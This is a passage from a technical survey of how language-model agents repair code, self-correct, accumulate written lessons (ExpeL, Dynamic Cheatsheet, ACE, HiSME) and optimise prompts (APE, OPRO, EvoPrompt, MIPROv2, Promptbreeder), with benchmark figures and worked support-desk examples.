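Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones on the same budget. They used HumanEval and 300 tasks from APPS, a set of harder programming problems, and gave every method the full set of tests, so the pass/fail signal was reliable. A model wrote several independent programs, then explained the errors in each failed program and repaired it. They compared the chance that at least one of these programs passed with the chance for the same total number of programs written independently.

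Repair sometimes did slightly better than generating the same number of independent programs, and sometimes did worse. On APPS, GPT-4 did best with many different starting points. Ten initial programs with one repair each (20 programs in total) succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 independent programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each (22 in total) succeeded only 0.97 times as often as 22 independent ones. GPT-3.5 made marginal gains on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs. The overall trends were the same when counting tokens instead of programs, which takes the explanations into account. This counts against a loop that follows a single line of attempts, as Reflexion does, because a poor first idea shapes every later attempt.

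The weak point was the explanation of the error. When Olausson and colleagues replaced a weaker model's explanations with those of a stronger one, repair beat independent attempts at every budget. They also asked 16 people to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% of the time with its own. Of the 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the people's. Some of the people said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

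More recent models repair their code more reliably. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to five attempts per problem. When a program failed, the model received it back with the raw error message and a request for a corrected version, without a separate reflection step. After four repairs, scores rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The first two repairs produced 76 to 95% of the gain.

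All seven models improved, which Arimbur presents as a change from earlier findings that weak models can't repair their own code. But the loop stopped as soon as a program passed, so the score could only rise or stay the same. The benchmark's tests both provided the error messages and decided the final score, so a score after five attempts isn't comparable with an ordinary one-attempt score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, 17.1 points, but it started from a low score, partly because the script had trouble extracting code from its long answers.

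Arimbur also found that asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step about the error added 5.5 points to the gain from the error message alone, so some written diagnosis still helps. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, where the message almost states the fix, but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave the wrong result. When Arimbur compared repair with independent attempts by tokens used, the better choice depended on the model, and repair became more attractive as models got more capable.

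### Self-correction without outside feedback

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has one model write an output, criticise it and revise it, without the outside signal that Reflexion uses. Each step has its own prompt, and the process runs for at most four rounds. Each revision prompt includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms. Self-Refine therefore keeps revising one output, whereas a Reflexion agent in ALFWorld starts the task over with a lesson in its prompt. The two methods are more similar for code, where Reflexion also shows the model its previous program, and the main difference is that Reflexion runs tests.

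Self-Refine did well on tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue responses to its first versions 74.6% of the time. People also preferred ChatGPT's revised outputs to all four outputs it produced without revision, a comparison that accounts for the extra model calls revision requires. On school maths, though, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain rose above 5 percentage points.

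When the loop failed to improve the output, the feedback was usually at fault. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 such cases in code optimisation and maths. The feedback misidentified the error's location in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, went further and argued that the successes reported for reasoning tasks came from access to the correct answers. They had models review and redo their answers for up to two rounds under two conditions. In one, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer. In the other, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about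 everyday knowledge.

| Model and dataset | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Up to two reviews, with correct answers as a stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

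Without the stop signal, no model improved. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. The stop signal prevents changes from right to wrong.

Even with the signal, little of the gain may come from reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that picked at random from the remaining options each time it was told its answer was wrong would fix half its errors in two rounds. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table, and GPT-4 from 82% to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached by reviewing its answers.

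Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent corrections made up for a poor first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. Self-Refine raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. Asking for all the words at the start gave 81.8%, and running the correction loop on those outputs lowered it to 75.1%. They also compared methods that used the same number of attempts. With nine responses each on GSM8K, several copies of a model debating an answer scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over independent responses scored 88.2%.

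Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar but more detailed conclusion in their 2024 review, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no convincing evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks using only their own prompted feedback. Correction did work with reliable outside information, such as the results of running code, and after large-scale fine-tuning for self-correction. It could also work unaided when checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

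Kamoi and colleagues accept Reflexion's household and coding experiments as realistic, since a simulator or an interpreter can also provide the feedback in real use. They class the HotpotQA experiments as unrealistic because those rely on the correct answers, which a user wouldn't have. They also ask researchers to give the first attempt as good a prompt as the correction step, and to compare the result with other methods that use a similar amount of computation.

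Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023. Kamoi and colleagues note that OpenAI has since trained a reasoning model, o1, to recognise its own mistakes. Later models can spot at least some of their errors, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it reread its illogical shortcuts in a separate session. Those cases were selected, but they suggest that a model may review its answer better in a fresh session than in the conversation that produced it.

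### Retry loops in agents now

Coding agents now routinely run tests, read the errors and edit the code, usually within one long session. Reflexion's short notes were partly a way to fit several failed attempts into the input limits of 2023. Limits are now much longer, so an agent can keep the record of its attempts in its input, and notes are most useful when that record grows too long or a new session begins. Valiente and Pilly (2024), in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, adapted Reflexion by having the model summarise its accumulated reflections instead of keeping only the last few. They also fine-tuned separate models to act and to reflect, and had the system reflect on successes as well as failures.

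With Mistral-7B on the 134 ALFWorld tasks, Valiente and Pilly's version of Reflexion succeeded in 45% of test episodes, and in 51% after five practice episodes per task. ReAct stayed at 35%. The gain is smaller than the one Shinn and colleagues found with GPT-3, and the fine-tuning may account for some of it. The totals aren't comparable, because Shinn and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, while Valiente and Pilly measured the share of successful episodes.

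A simulator also allows a clean restart after each failure, which real work often doesn't. An agent can rewrite a function repeatedly, but it can't unsend an email and may not be able to undo a booking. For tasks like these, the retries must use a copy or a draft, with a check that can detect failure before the action becomes final.

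## Carrying lessons to new tasks: ExpeL and its successors

Unlike Reflexion's notes, the lessons that ExpeL draws from its training tasks are meant for new tasks, including ones the agent can't retry. Zhao and colleagues call these lessons "insights".

### From attempts to insights

GPT-3.5 attempts the training tasks, with up to three Reflexion retries for each one it fails. GPT-4 then reads the stored trajectories in two passes. In the first, it compares a failed and a successful trajectory for the same task, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference. In the second, it reads groups of successes from different tasks and looks for patterns they share. Each time, it also sees the current list of insights and can make up to four changes, each of which adds, edits, upvotes or downvotes an insight.

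A new insight starts with a count of two. An edit or an upvote adds one, a downvote subtracts one, and the system deletes the insight when its count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues chose this scheme because even a successful trajectory can contain poor decisions that lead to a misleading insight.

Suppose the support desk has an agent that changes bookings. The table follows one invented insight through the process.

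| What GPT-4 reads | Change | The insight afterwards | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure in which the booking tool refused a time and the agent gave up, and a success in which it opened the calendar first | Add | Open the calendar before you move a visit. | 2 |
| A similar pair, for a customer who wanted an extra visit | Edit | Open the calendar before you move or add a visit. | 3 |
| Successes in which the agent ignored the calendar and picked one of the free times listed in the tool's refusal | Downvote | Unchanged | 2 |
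| Two more groups like the last one | Downvote, twice | Deleted | 0 |

The first insight was wrong about why the agent failed. The agent's mistake was to give up after the refusal, but the first pair of trajectories fitted both explanations. When GPT-4 first downvoted this insight, it could also add a better one: "If the tool refuses a time, choose one of the free times it offers." The count reflects only GPT-4's opinion, because ExpeL never runs tasks with and without an insight to see whether it helps.

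At test time, the prompt holds up to six retrieved successes for HotpotQA, and two for ALFWorld or WebShop, alongside the insights.

### What ExpeL gained

Zhao and colleagues compared the full system with plain ReAct and with versions that used only the insights or only the retrieved successes. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of tasks solved, and the WebShop row gives the average score, from 0 to 1, for how well the purchase matched the request.

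| Benchmark | ReAct | Insights only | Retrieved successes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28 | 36 | 31 | 39 |
| ALFWorld | 40 | 50 | 55 | 59 |
| WebShop | 0.665 | 0.675 | 0.670 | 0.701 |

The gain on ALFWorld is about 25 of 134 tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. The gain on HotpotQA is 11 of 100 questions, so it is probably real but imprecise. Combining the two kinds of text beat the better one alone by only 3 or 4 points, which could be chance. Performance on WebShop, where Reflexion had also failed, improved little.

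Insights helped more on HotpotQA, where the agent has to decide what to search for and when to stop. One insight was that the answer might be in the observations already made. When asked which team a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" had led to victory in 1939, the ReAct agent reported that no information was available. The ExpeL agent reread its search results and correctly guessed the Oklahoma Sooners. A wrong answer and "unknown" both score zero on HotpotQA, so guessing has no penalty. At a support desk, where a confident wrong answer may be worse than none, the same insight could do harm.

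With one attempt per task, ExpeL scored 39% on HotpotQA and 59% on ALFWorld, about as well as Reflexion after three retries (40% and 54%). Reflexion needs feedback at test time on whether its answer was wrong, whereas ExpeL needs that feedback only during training.

The quality of the insights depended on who wrote them and what material they used. On HotpotQA, the agent scored 39% with insights that GPT-4 wrote from the trajectories alone. It scored 32% with insights from GPT-3.5, and the same with insights that people wrote after studying the agent's mistakes. When GPT-4 also saw the agent's own Reflexion notes, the score fell to 29%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of those notes contained false claims.

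ExpeL also tested whether insights carry over to a different kind of task. GPT-4 rewrote its list of HotpotQA insights as a paragraph of advice for FEVER, where the agent checks claims using the same Wikipedia tools. The advice raised ReAct's score on FEVER from 63% to 70% when GPT-4 had seen some FEVER examples while rewriting, and to 65% when it hadn't. The advice was mostly general, such as making the search query precise and splitting a claim into parts. GPT-4 might have written much of it without any HotpotQA experience, and the experiment had no control for that.

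### Taking notes during use

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, did without a training stage. Their system answers task $i$ with its current notes $M_i$ in the prompt, then updates the notes:

$$y_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, y_i).$$

Gen and Cur are the same model with different prompts. Cur has no access to the correct answer when it judges whether $y_i$ contains anything worth keeping.

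The largest gain came on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the solver combines four given numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles without notes and 99% when it had both notes and similar past answers retrieved for it. Early in the sequence, it wrote a Python program that tried every combination, then stored and reused it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and went from 12% to 14%.

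On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Claude's score rose from 23.3% to 50.0%. It scored 36.7% with the same detailed instructions and an empty set of notes, so half the gain came from the instructions, and the remaining half amounts to four problems.

### When rewriting erases detail

In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model has to write out all its notes again after each task. Suzgun and colleagues saw it write something like "Previous content preserved" in place of the notes. The next prompt contains that phrase, and the notes are lost.

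*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe case of an agent's notes collapsing on AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 updates the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. This single case doesn't show how often such collapses happen. Collapses are easy to spot if the system logs the length of its notes after every update and keeps the old versions.

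Their own system, ACE, avoids full rewrites by storing the notes as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. One model call reads a trajectory and extracts lessons, and another turns them into a few new or changed items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so the model never has to reproduce the other items. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, ACE raised the average score by up to 17.1 points, from 42.4%, using only feedback from running the code.

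Rules can also lose detail gradually as a model makes them more general. Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues (2024), in *METAREFLECTION*, describe a rule that told an agent to include a person's profession when searching for that person. After a failure on a question about films, the model may merge the two lessons into advice to add "secondary keywords" when searching for any entity, which a weaker model may find too vague to apply. MetaReflection therefore tests each new list and returns to the previous one if the new one does no better. The gains over plain GPT-4 ranged from 4% to 16.82%. But the test uses a batch of four training tasks and a sample of five validation tasks at most, so chance will often determine which list is kept.

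Editing items separately doesn't stop an agent from losing abilities. In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) tracked 57 AppWorld tasks over 30 updates. Every set-up they tracked solved each task at some point, but no single version of the notes solved them all. Even in the two steadiest set-ups, the agent failed about 12 to 13% of the tasks with the current notes but had solved them within the last five versions. Some of this is probably chance, because a task that the agent solves half the time will switch between success and failure even when the notes don't change.

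Vassilyev and colleagues tested six additions to a simplified ACE. Two address forgetting. One repeats failed tasks in later batches until the agent has passed them several times in a row, and the other gives the editing model a running log of past changes and the reasons for them. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and then GPT-5.4 Nano, with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the notes.

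| Benchmark | Starting notes | ACE | ACE with all six additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 78.0 / 81.5 | 83.3 / 86.9 | 89.3 / 89.1 |
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 64.3 / 75.8 | 69.1 / 80.7 | 71.9 / 83.7 |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | 28.9 / 40.7 | 37.3 / 50.0 | 37.3 / 51.3 |
| RewardBench2 (ranking answers) | 75.9 / 67.2 | 79.2 / 62.7 | 82.4 / 69.8 |

ACE improved on the starting notes in seven of the eight cases, so written lessons still help models from 2026. The six additions brought further gains in seven cases, though several of those differences are within noise. They helped most when the notes started out empty. In that setting, Flash Lite reached 44.2% on the harder AppWorld tasks with ACE and 72.4% with all six additions.

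### Notes that are wrong or too narrow

A faulty note can lower the score below the no-notes baseline or cause the same mistake across similar tasks. With the basic Dynamic Cheatsheet, GPT-4o's score on a set of engineering questions fell from 53.2% to 44.0%. Suzgun and colleagues found that small models such as GPT-4o-mini produced too few correct solutions to build useful notes.

Comparing several attempts at one task makes a wrong diagnosis less likely. GRPO does this when it trains weights. It runs the model several times on each problem and scores attempt $i$ relative to its group:

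$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If two of five attempts are right, the right ones get about +1.22 and the wrong ones about −0.82, and training makes the right ones more probable. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the groups but replaces these numbers with words. The model summarises the five attempts, explains why some succeeded and others failed, and uses the explanation to add, change or delete items in a list of lessons. It skips groups in which every attempt got the same score, since there is nothing to compare.

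The method used 100 training problems and cost about $18. With DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and a code interpreter, it raised accuracy from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. With one attempt per training problem instead of five, the AIME 2025 score was 69.3%. When the model wrote lessons without attempting any problems, it scored 67.3%. ExpeL's FEVER test lacked this control. Each figure averages 32 runs, but a few of the 30 problems could account for much of the gain.

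A different kind of bad note appeared on RewardBench2, where the task is to judge which answer is best. ACE lowered Nano's score from 67.2% to 62.7%, which Vassilyev and colleagues attribute to ACE writing step-by-step procedures that got in the way of judgement. Adding groups of attempts to ACE raised the score to 77.8%. Another of their additions has the model classify each failure as a gap in the notes, chance variation or a task beyond the agent, and discourages edits after chance failures. This beat plain ACE in seven of the eight cases without extra runs of the agent.

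Some notes are accurate but apply to only one task, so ExpeL prompts GPT-4 to keep every insight general and not to mention particular trials. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Live More Than Once*, rely more on testing. Their system, HiSME, stores skills, which are reusable functions, workflows or pieces of domain knowledge. One component looks for structure that several trajectories share. Without it, the agent's score on a tool-use benchmark fell from 78% to 54%, below the 58% it scored with no skills.

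HiSME also writes tests for each skill and releases a revised version only if it passes. After each task, a model labels the skills in the prompt as helpful, harmful or neutral, and the system disables a skill that collects enough harmful labels and too few helpful ones. Revisions are often small. For example, HiSME narrowed a skill for confirming share orders so that it applies only straight after the agent places an order.

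On the 50 test tasks of that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 58.0% without skills and 80.0% with HiSME over three runs. On 30 Minecraft tasks, HiSME raised its score from 68.9% to 85.6%. AWM, a rival method that stores workflows, lowered the Minecraft score to 56.7%, so a skill store can hurt performance. HiSME also keeps a few rules for writing skills, learned from how earlier skills turned out. Some of these rules are meant to prevent skills from being triggered by surface words such as "urgent", a mistake a support desk could easily make.

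Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can be wrong, so a useful skill may be removed or a harmful one kept. The direct check is to run the validation set with and without the suspect note. For the support desk, that takes 132 calls per note, but most notes change too few answers for a difference to show up in 66 messages. It makes more sense to test notes in groups, or to test those that appear in the prompts of many failed tasks.

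### Retrieving notes and paying for them

Systems with many notes can't put all of them into every prompt, so they retrieve the ones that seem relevant. On ALFWorld, ExpeL solved 59% of tasks when it retrieved stored successes from similar tasks, but 42.5% when it picked them at random, barely above ReAct's 40%.

A retrieved note can also mislead. On ALFWorld tasks that involve cleaning an object, ExpeL solved 87% with insights alone and 74% with retrieved successes added, though there were few such tasks. GPT-4o scored 57.1% on hard science questions without notes and 55.1% when the prompt included its own answers to similar questions. The two-point drop is within noise, but Suzgun and colleagues read the outputs and found that poor examples had confused the model. The sign of this is a trajectory that follows the steps of a stored case even though the new task differs, and finding it requires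 a record of which notes each prompt contained.

HiSME reduces the risk by ranking skills not just on similar wording but also on whether they fit the task's tools and subject and how reliable they have proved so far. It never retrieves disabled skills.

Notes also lengthen the prompt. ExpeL used an average of 4,310 tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 1,320 for ReAct. Keeping the full history isn't a good alternative to selecting notes. When Suzgun and colleagues put all earlier questions and answers into the prompt, Claude scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% using selected notes, and GPT-4o fell from 20.0% to 13.3%.

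ACE controls length by comparing embeddings to find and remove near-duplicate items. It does this either after each update or once the notes no longer fit in the context window. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), an agent chooses how to organise the notes, and their length ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. The paper reports that this method needed 4.8 times fewer rollouts than ACE.

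At the support desk's assumed prices, 18,000 tokens of notes would add $900 to the cost of 100,000 messages, or $90 with the discount for repeated text. The discount covers only the part of the prompt before the first change, so a system that edits an early item after every message loses most of the discount. Updating the notes once a day would keep the discount and let someone read the changes first.

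## Searching for prompts by score: APE, OPRO and Promptbreeder

ExpeL and its successors have a model read trajectories and write down lessons. A cruder approach searches for prompts without reading trajectories, using only a metric and enough runs. An optimiser model writes many prompts, the target model answers a batch of labelled examples with each one, and the search keeps the highest-scoring prompts.

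All methods of this kind repeatedly propose prompts, score them and keep some. They differ in what the optimiser model is given before it proposes new prompts, and in how they decide which prompts to keep and how many times to run each one.

### APE: write many instructions and keep the best

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which has a model guess an instruction from solved examples. APE shows the model a few inputs and outputs, tells it that a friend produced the outputs by following an instruction, and asks what the instruction was. Given five support messages with their urgency labels, the model might answer "Decide how soon staff must respond" on one try and "Rate how upset the writer sounds" on another. APE collects about 50 such guesses and scores them. This is called generate-and-select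 because APE doesn't create candidates by revising earlier ones.

To save runs, APE scores every candidate on a small batch, drops the weak ones, and scores the survivors on fresh examples. Suppose there are 16 candidates and 1,280 answers to divide among them. An equal split gives each candidate 80 answers. If instead all 16 get 20 answers, the best eight get 40 more, the best four another 80, and the best two another 160, each round uses 320 answers and the two finalists end up with 300 each. That roughly halves the standard error of the finalists' scores compared with the equal split. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) describes later methods that build on this idea. CAPO races candidates against one another, and TRIPLE treats the choice as best-arm identification, the statistical problem of finding the best of several options with a fixed number of trials.

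With text-davinci-002 as both optimiser and target, APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 small language tasks and on 17 of 21 harder ones. Using the model's first guess without selection did worse on all 24 small tasks. Larger pools of candidates helped up to a point, and 64 were enough to match the human-written instructions.

Zhou and colleagues also tried an iterative version, where the model paraphrased the best candidates and the search started again. The average candidate improved, but the top one hardly changed, and progress levelled off after about three rounds. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, so it can't add a rule that every candidate lacks.

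### OPRO: show the optimiser the scores

In APE, the model writes the first pool of candidates before any of them has a score. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which gives the optimiser model the 20 best instructions so far, each with its score, in order from worst to best. The input also contains three solved examples and a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The optimiser model writes eight new instructions, the target model tries out each one, and the updated list goes into the next step.

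On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues scored every instruction on the same 3.5% of the training questions, about 261. A full run of 200 steps could test 1,600 instructions, using more than 400,000 answers. The main target model was PaLM 2-L, a Google model trained only to continue text. One run started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on the test set. By the sixth step it had found "Let's do the math!" (76.3%), and at step 107 it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" (80.2%). For comparison, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%.

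As a control, the optimiser model wrote 50 instructions at once, without feedback from scores. The best of the 50 was still the starting instruction, whereas OPRO had found a better one, "Let's do the math!", within 48 candidates. The control also did worse on a second task, by 4.5 points. This is fair evidence that the scores guided the search, although it covers only two tasks.

Removing the scores from the list made the search worse, and so did reversing or shuffling the order. Yang and colleagues suspect that the optimiser model imitates whatever comes last, as GPT-3 did with the labels in its demonstrations. OPRO also needs an optimiser model that can find a pattern in the list. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reran the method on GSM8K with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion weights and with Gemini Pro, and argues that small models are limited as optimisers.

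### EvoPrompt: combine and mutate

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evolves a population of prompts. In its genetic-algorithm version, the program draws two parent prompts at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. A language model combines them into one prompt (crossover) and then changes some wording (mutation). Once there are as many new prompts as existing ones, the program keeps the higher-scoring half of the combined group.

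Drawing parents this way favours good prompts only slightly. If ten prompts have scores from 70% to 79%, the best has a 10.6% chance of being drawn and the worst has 9.4%. Almost all the selection happens when the weaker half is discarded, so when Guo and colleagues drew parents uniformly at random instead, the average score over two tasks fell only from 48.17 to 47.50.

The other version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm that moves a list of numbers in the direction of the difference between two others. The model rewrites only the parts where two prompts differ, because whatever good prompts have in common is probably worth keeping. It works the rewritten parts into the best prompt so far, then mixes the result with an existing prompt. The new prompt replaces the existing one if it scores higher. On a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, the small model Alpaca-7b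 scored 75.6% when only the differing parts could be rewritten and 69.9% when any part could be.

Across seven classification datasets, Alpaca-7b averaged 71.1% with human-written instructions, 73.8% with APE's, and 76.3% and 77.1% with those from the two versions of EvoPrompt. On 22 hard reasoning tasks, the two versions improved GPT-3.5's average score by 2.5 and 3.5 points over the prompt "Let's think step by step", in a single run of each.

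EvoPrompt's optimiser model never sees an example of the task, so the starting prompts have to describe it. When Yang and colleagues started EvoPrompt on GSM8K from "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer.", both versions of the method made the score worse. The comparison is harsh, since Guo and colleagues designed EvoPrompt to start from good human-written prompts, but it shows that the method relies on those prompts for information about the task.

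### MIPROv2: choose instructions and demonstrations together

The methods so far mostly search for instructions, not demonstrations. DSPy, the library behind the support desk's tutorial, treats both as settings an optimiser can fill in. A developer declares the inputs and outputs of each model call, connects the calls in ordinary Python code, and supplies a metric. The library then builds the prompts.

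Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, designed the optimiser MIPRO for such programs. Its current version, MIPROv2, works in three steps according to DSPy's documentation:

1. It runs the program on training examples and keeps the successful runs as demonstrations for each call, so the developer needs correct answers only for the final output.
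2. An optimiser model writes candidate instructions for each call, after reading a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code, some of the demonstrations and a random tip such as "be concise".
3. A statistical procedure looks for the best combination.

Two calls, each with ten candidate instructions and ten candidate sets of demonstrations, give 10,000 combinations. MIPROv2 therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a surrogate model that takes little compute to run to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. The surrogate, a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, separates the high-scoring trials from the rest. It estimates how often each choice $c$ appears among the high-scoring trials, $\ell(c)$, and among the rest, $g(c)$, and favours choices with a high ratio $\ell(c)/g(c)$.

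Suppose the search has run 12 trials with three instructions and counts the best three as good. Instruction A appears in two good trials and two of the other nine, B in one good trial and three others, and C in no good trials and four others. After adding one to every count so that no frequency is zero, we divide each instruction's frequency in the good trials by its frequency in the others. This gives A $(3/6)/(3/12) = 2$, B $(2/6)/(4/12) = 1$ and C $(1/6)/(5/12) = 0.4$, so the next trial will probably use A. MIPRO's estimator also models choices jointly, so it can learn that an instruction works only with certain demonstrations.

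Each trial scores a combination on a minibatch, by default 35 validation examples. At 75% accuracy, that score has a standard error of 7 points, which is too noisy to judge a single combination. But an instruction that has appeared in ten trials has been scored on 350 answers, with a standard error of about 2 points, and the surrogate can use all of them. After every five trials, the optimiser takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the full validation set. At the end, it returns the combination with the highest full score. With 300 validation messages, the limit for a medium-sized run in an older version of DSPy's documentation, thirty trials need 1,050 minibatch answers and six full scores of 300 answers each. That makes 2,850 answers, compared with 9,000 if every trial used the full set.

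Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks, with Llama 3 8B as the target model and GPT-3.5 writing the instructions. The table gives test scores in per cent, averaged over five runs. The instructions-only column shows MIPRO without demonstrations, and the demonstrations-only column shows a random search over sets of successful runs.

| Task | Starting prompt | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
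|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic with nested negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA with format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Finding evidence for claims | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Iris flowers | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris flowers, typo in the prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease, yes or no | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

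Demonstrations helped more than instructions on every task except one, where the required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. An instruction can state rules like these, which a few examples can't cover. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues conclude that good demonstrations teach reasoning as well as format. The heart disease result is weak support for that, because 26.8% is far below the 50% that guessing would give on a yes/no question. The model was probably failing systematically, perhaps by giving answers the metric rejected, and almost any correct example might have fixed that.

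MIPRO's main limitation is that it fixes the pool of candidates before the search begins. The surrogate can find the best combination in the pool, but it can't add a rule that none of the candidates contain. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that their instruction-writing models often failed to infer a task's rules unless the starting prompt already contained them.

### Promptbreeder: evolve the instructions for rewriting too

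OPRO and EvoPrompt rely on a fixed, human-written request for new prompts. In Promptbreeder, Fernando and colleagues let that request evolve as well.

Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units, each with two task prompts and a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task prompts. The target model reads the question with the first task prompt and writes some working, then reads the working with the second task prompt and gives the answer. In the few-shot version, a unit also includes two or three pieces of working that led to correct answers.

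To create the first units, the program combines a random mutation prompt, a random thinking style and a short description of the task, and a language model writes a task prompt from the combined text. The thinking styles are general problem-solving advice, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?", and they make the first prompts more varied.

Evolution then proceeds by binary tournaments. The program picks two units and scores each on 100 random training questions. The winner stays, and a mutated copy of it overwrites the loser. Suppose that at the support desk these two units meet (the texts and scores are invented):

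| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| First task prompt | Look for a deadline, a hazard or a stopped service. | Describe the mood of the writer. |
| Second task prompt | Give the urgency as low, medium or high. | Give the urgency as low, medium or high. |
| Mutation prompt | Explain the instruction to a new employee. | Make the instruction more fun. |
| Correct out of 100 | 71 | 64 |

Unit A wins, and a mutated copy of it replaces B. To mutate the copy, the language model receives A's mutation prompt followed by A's first task prompt and might write, "Check whether anyone could get hurt, whether something has stopped working, and when the writer needs help." The copy with this new text competes in later tournaments.

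If the true accuracies of two units are 70% and 66%, the worse one wins about a quarter of the time. Repeated tournaments make up for some of these errors but require many model calls. A run took 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations of 100 questions, with two calls per question, or 200,000 to 400,000 calls in total.

For each mutation, the program picks at random from nine operators, which Fernando and colleagues group into five classes.

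| Class | How the new text comes about |
|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The model rewrites the task prompt as the mutation prompt asks, or writes a new one from the task description alone |
| Estimation of distribution | The model continues a list of prompts from the current population, or a list of past champions |
| Hypermutation | The model writes a new mutation prompt, then uses it to rewrite the task prompt |
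| Lamarckian mutation | The model reads working that led to a correct answer and guesses the instruction behind it, much as in APE |
| Crossover and shuffling | A task prompt from another unit replaces the current one, or new pieces of correct working replace old ones |

Hypermutation makes Promptbreeder self-referential. Let $P$ be a task prompt, $M$ a mutation prompt and $H$ the fixed text "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". Ordinary mutation computes $P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P)$, where $+$ joins two texts. Hypermutation first computes $M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$ and then $P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M' + P)$. In the example, the model might turn A's mutation prompt into "Rewrite the instruction in plain words and give a reason for each check", and then apply this new mutation prompt to the task prompt. The new unit contains both $M'$ and $P'$, so a mutation prompt that produces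 good task prompts tends to spread with them.

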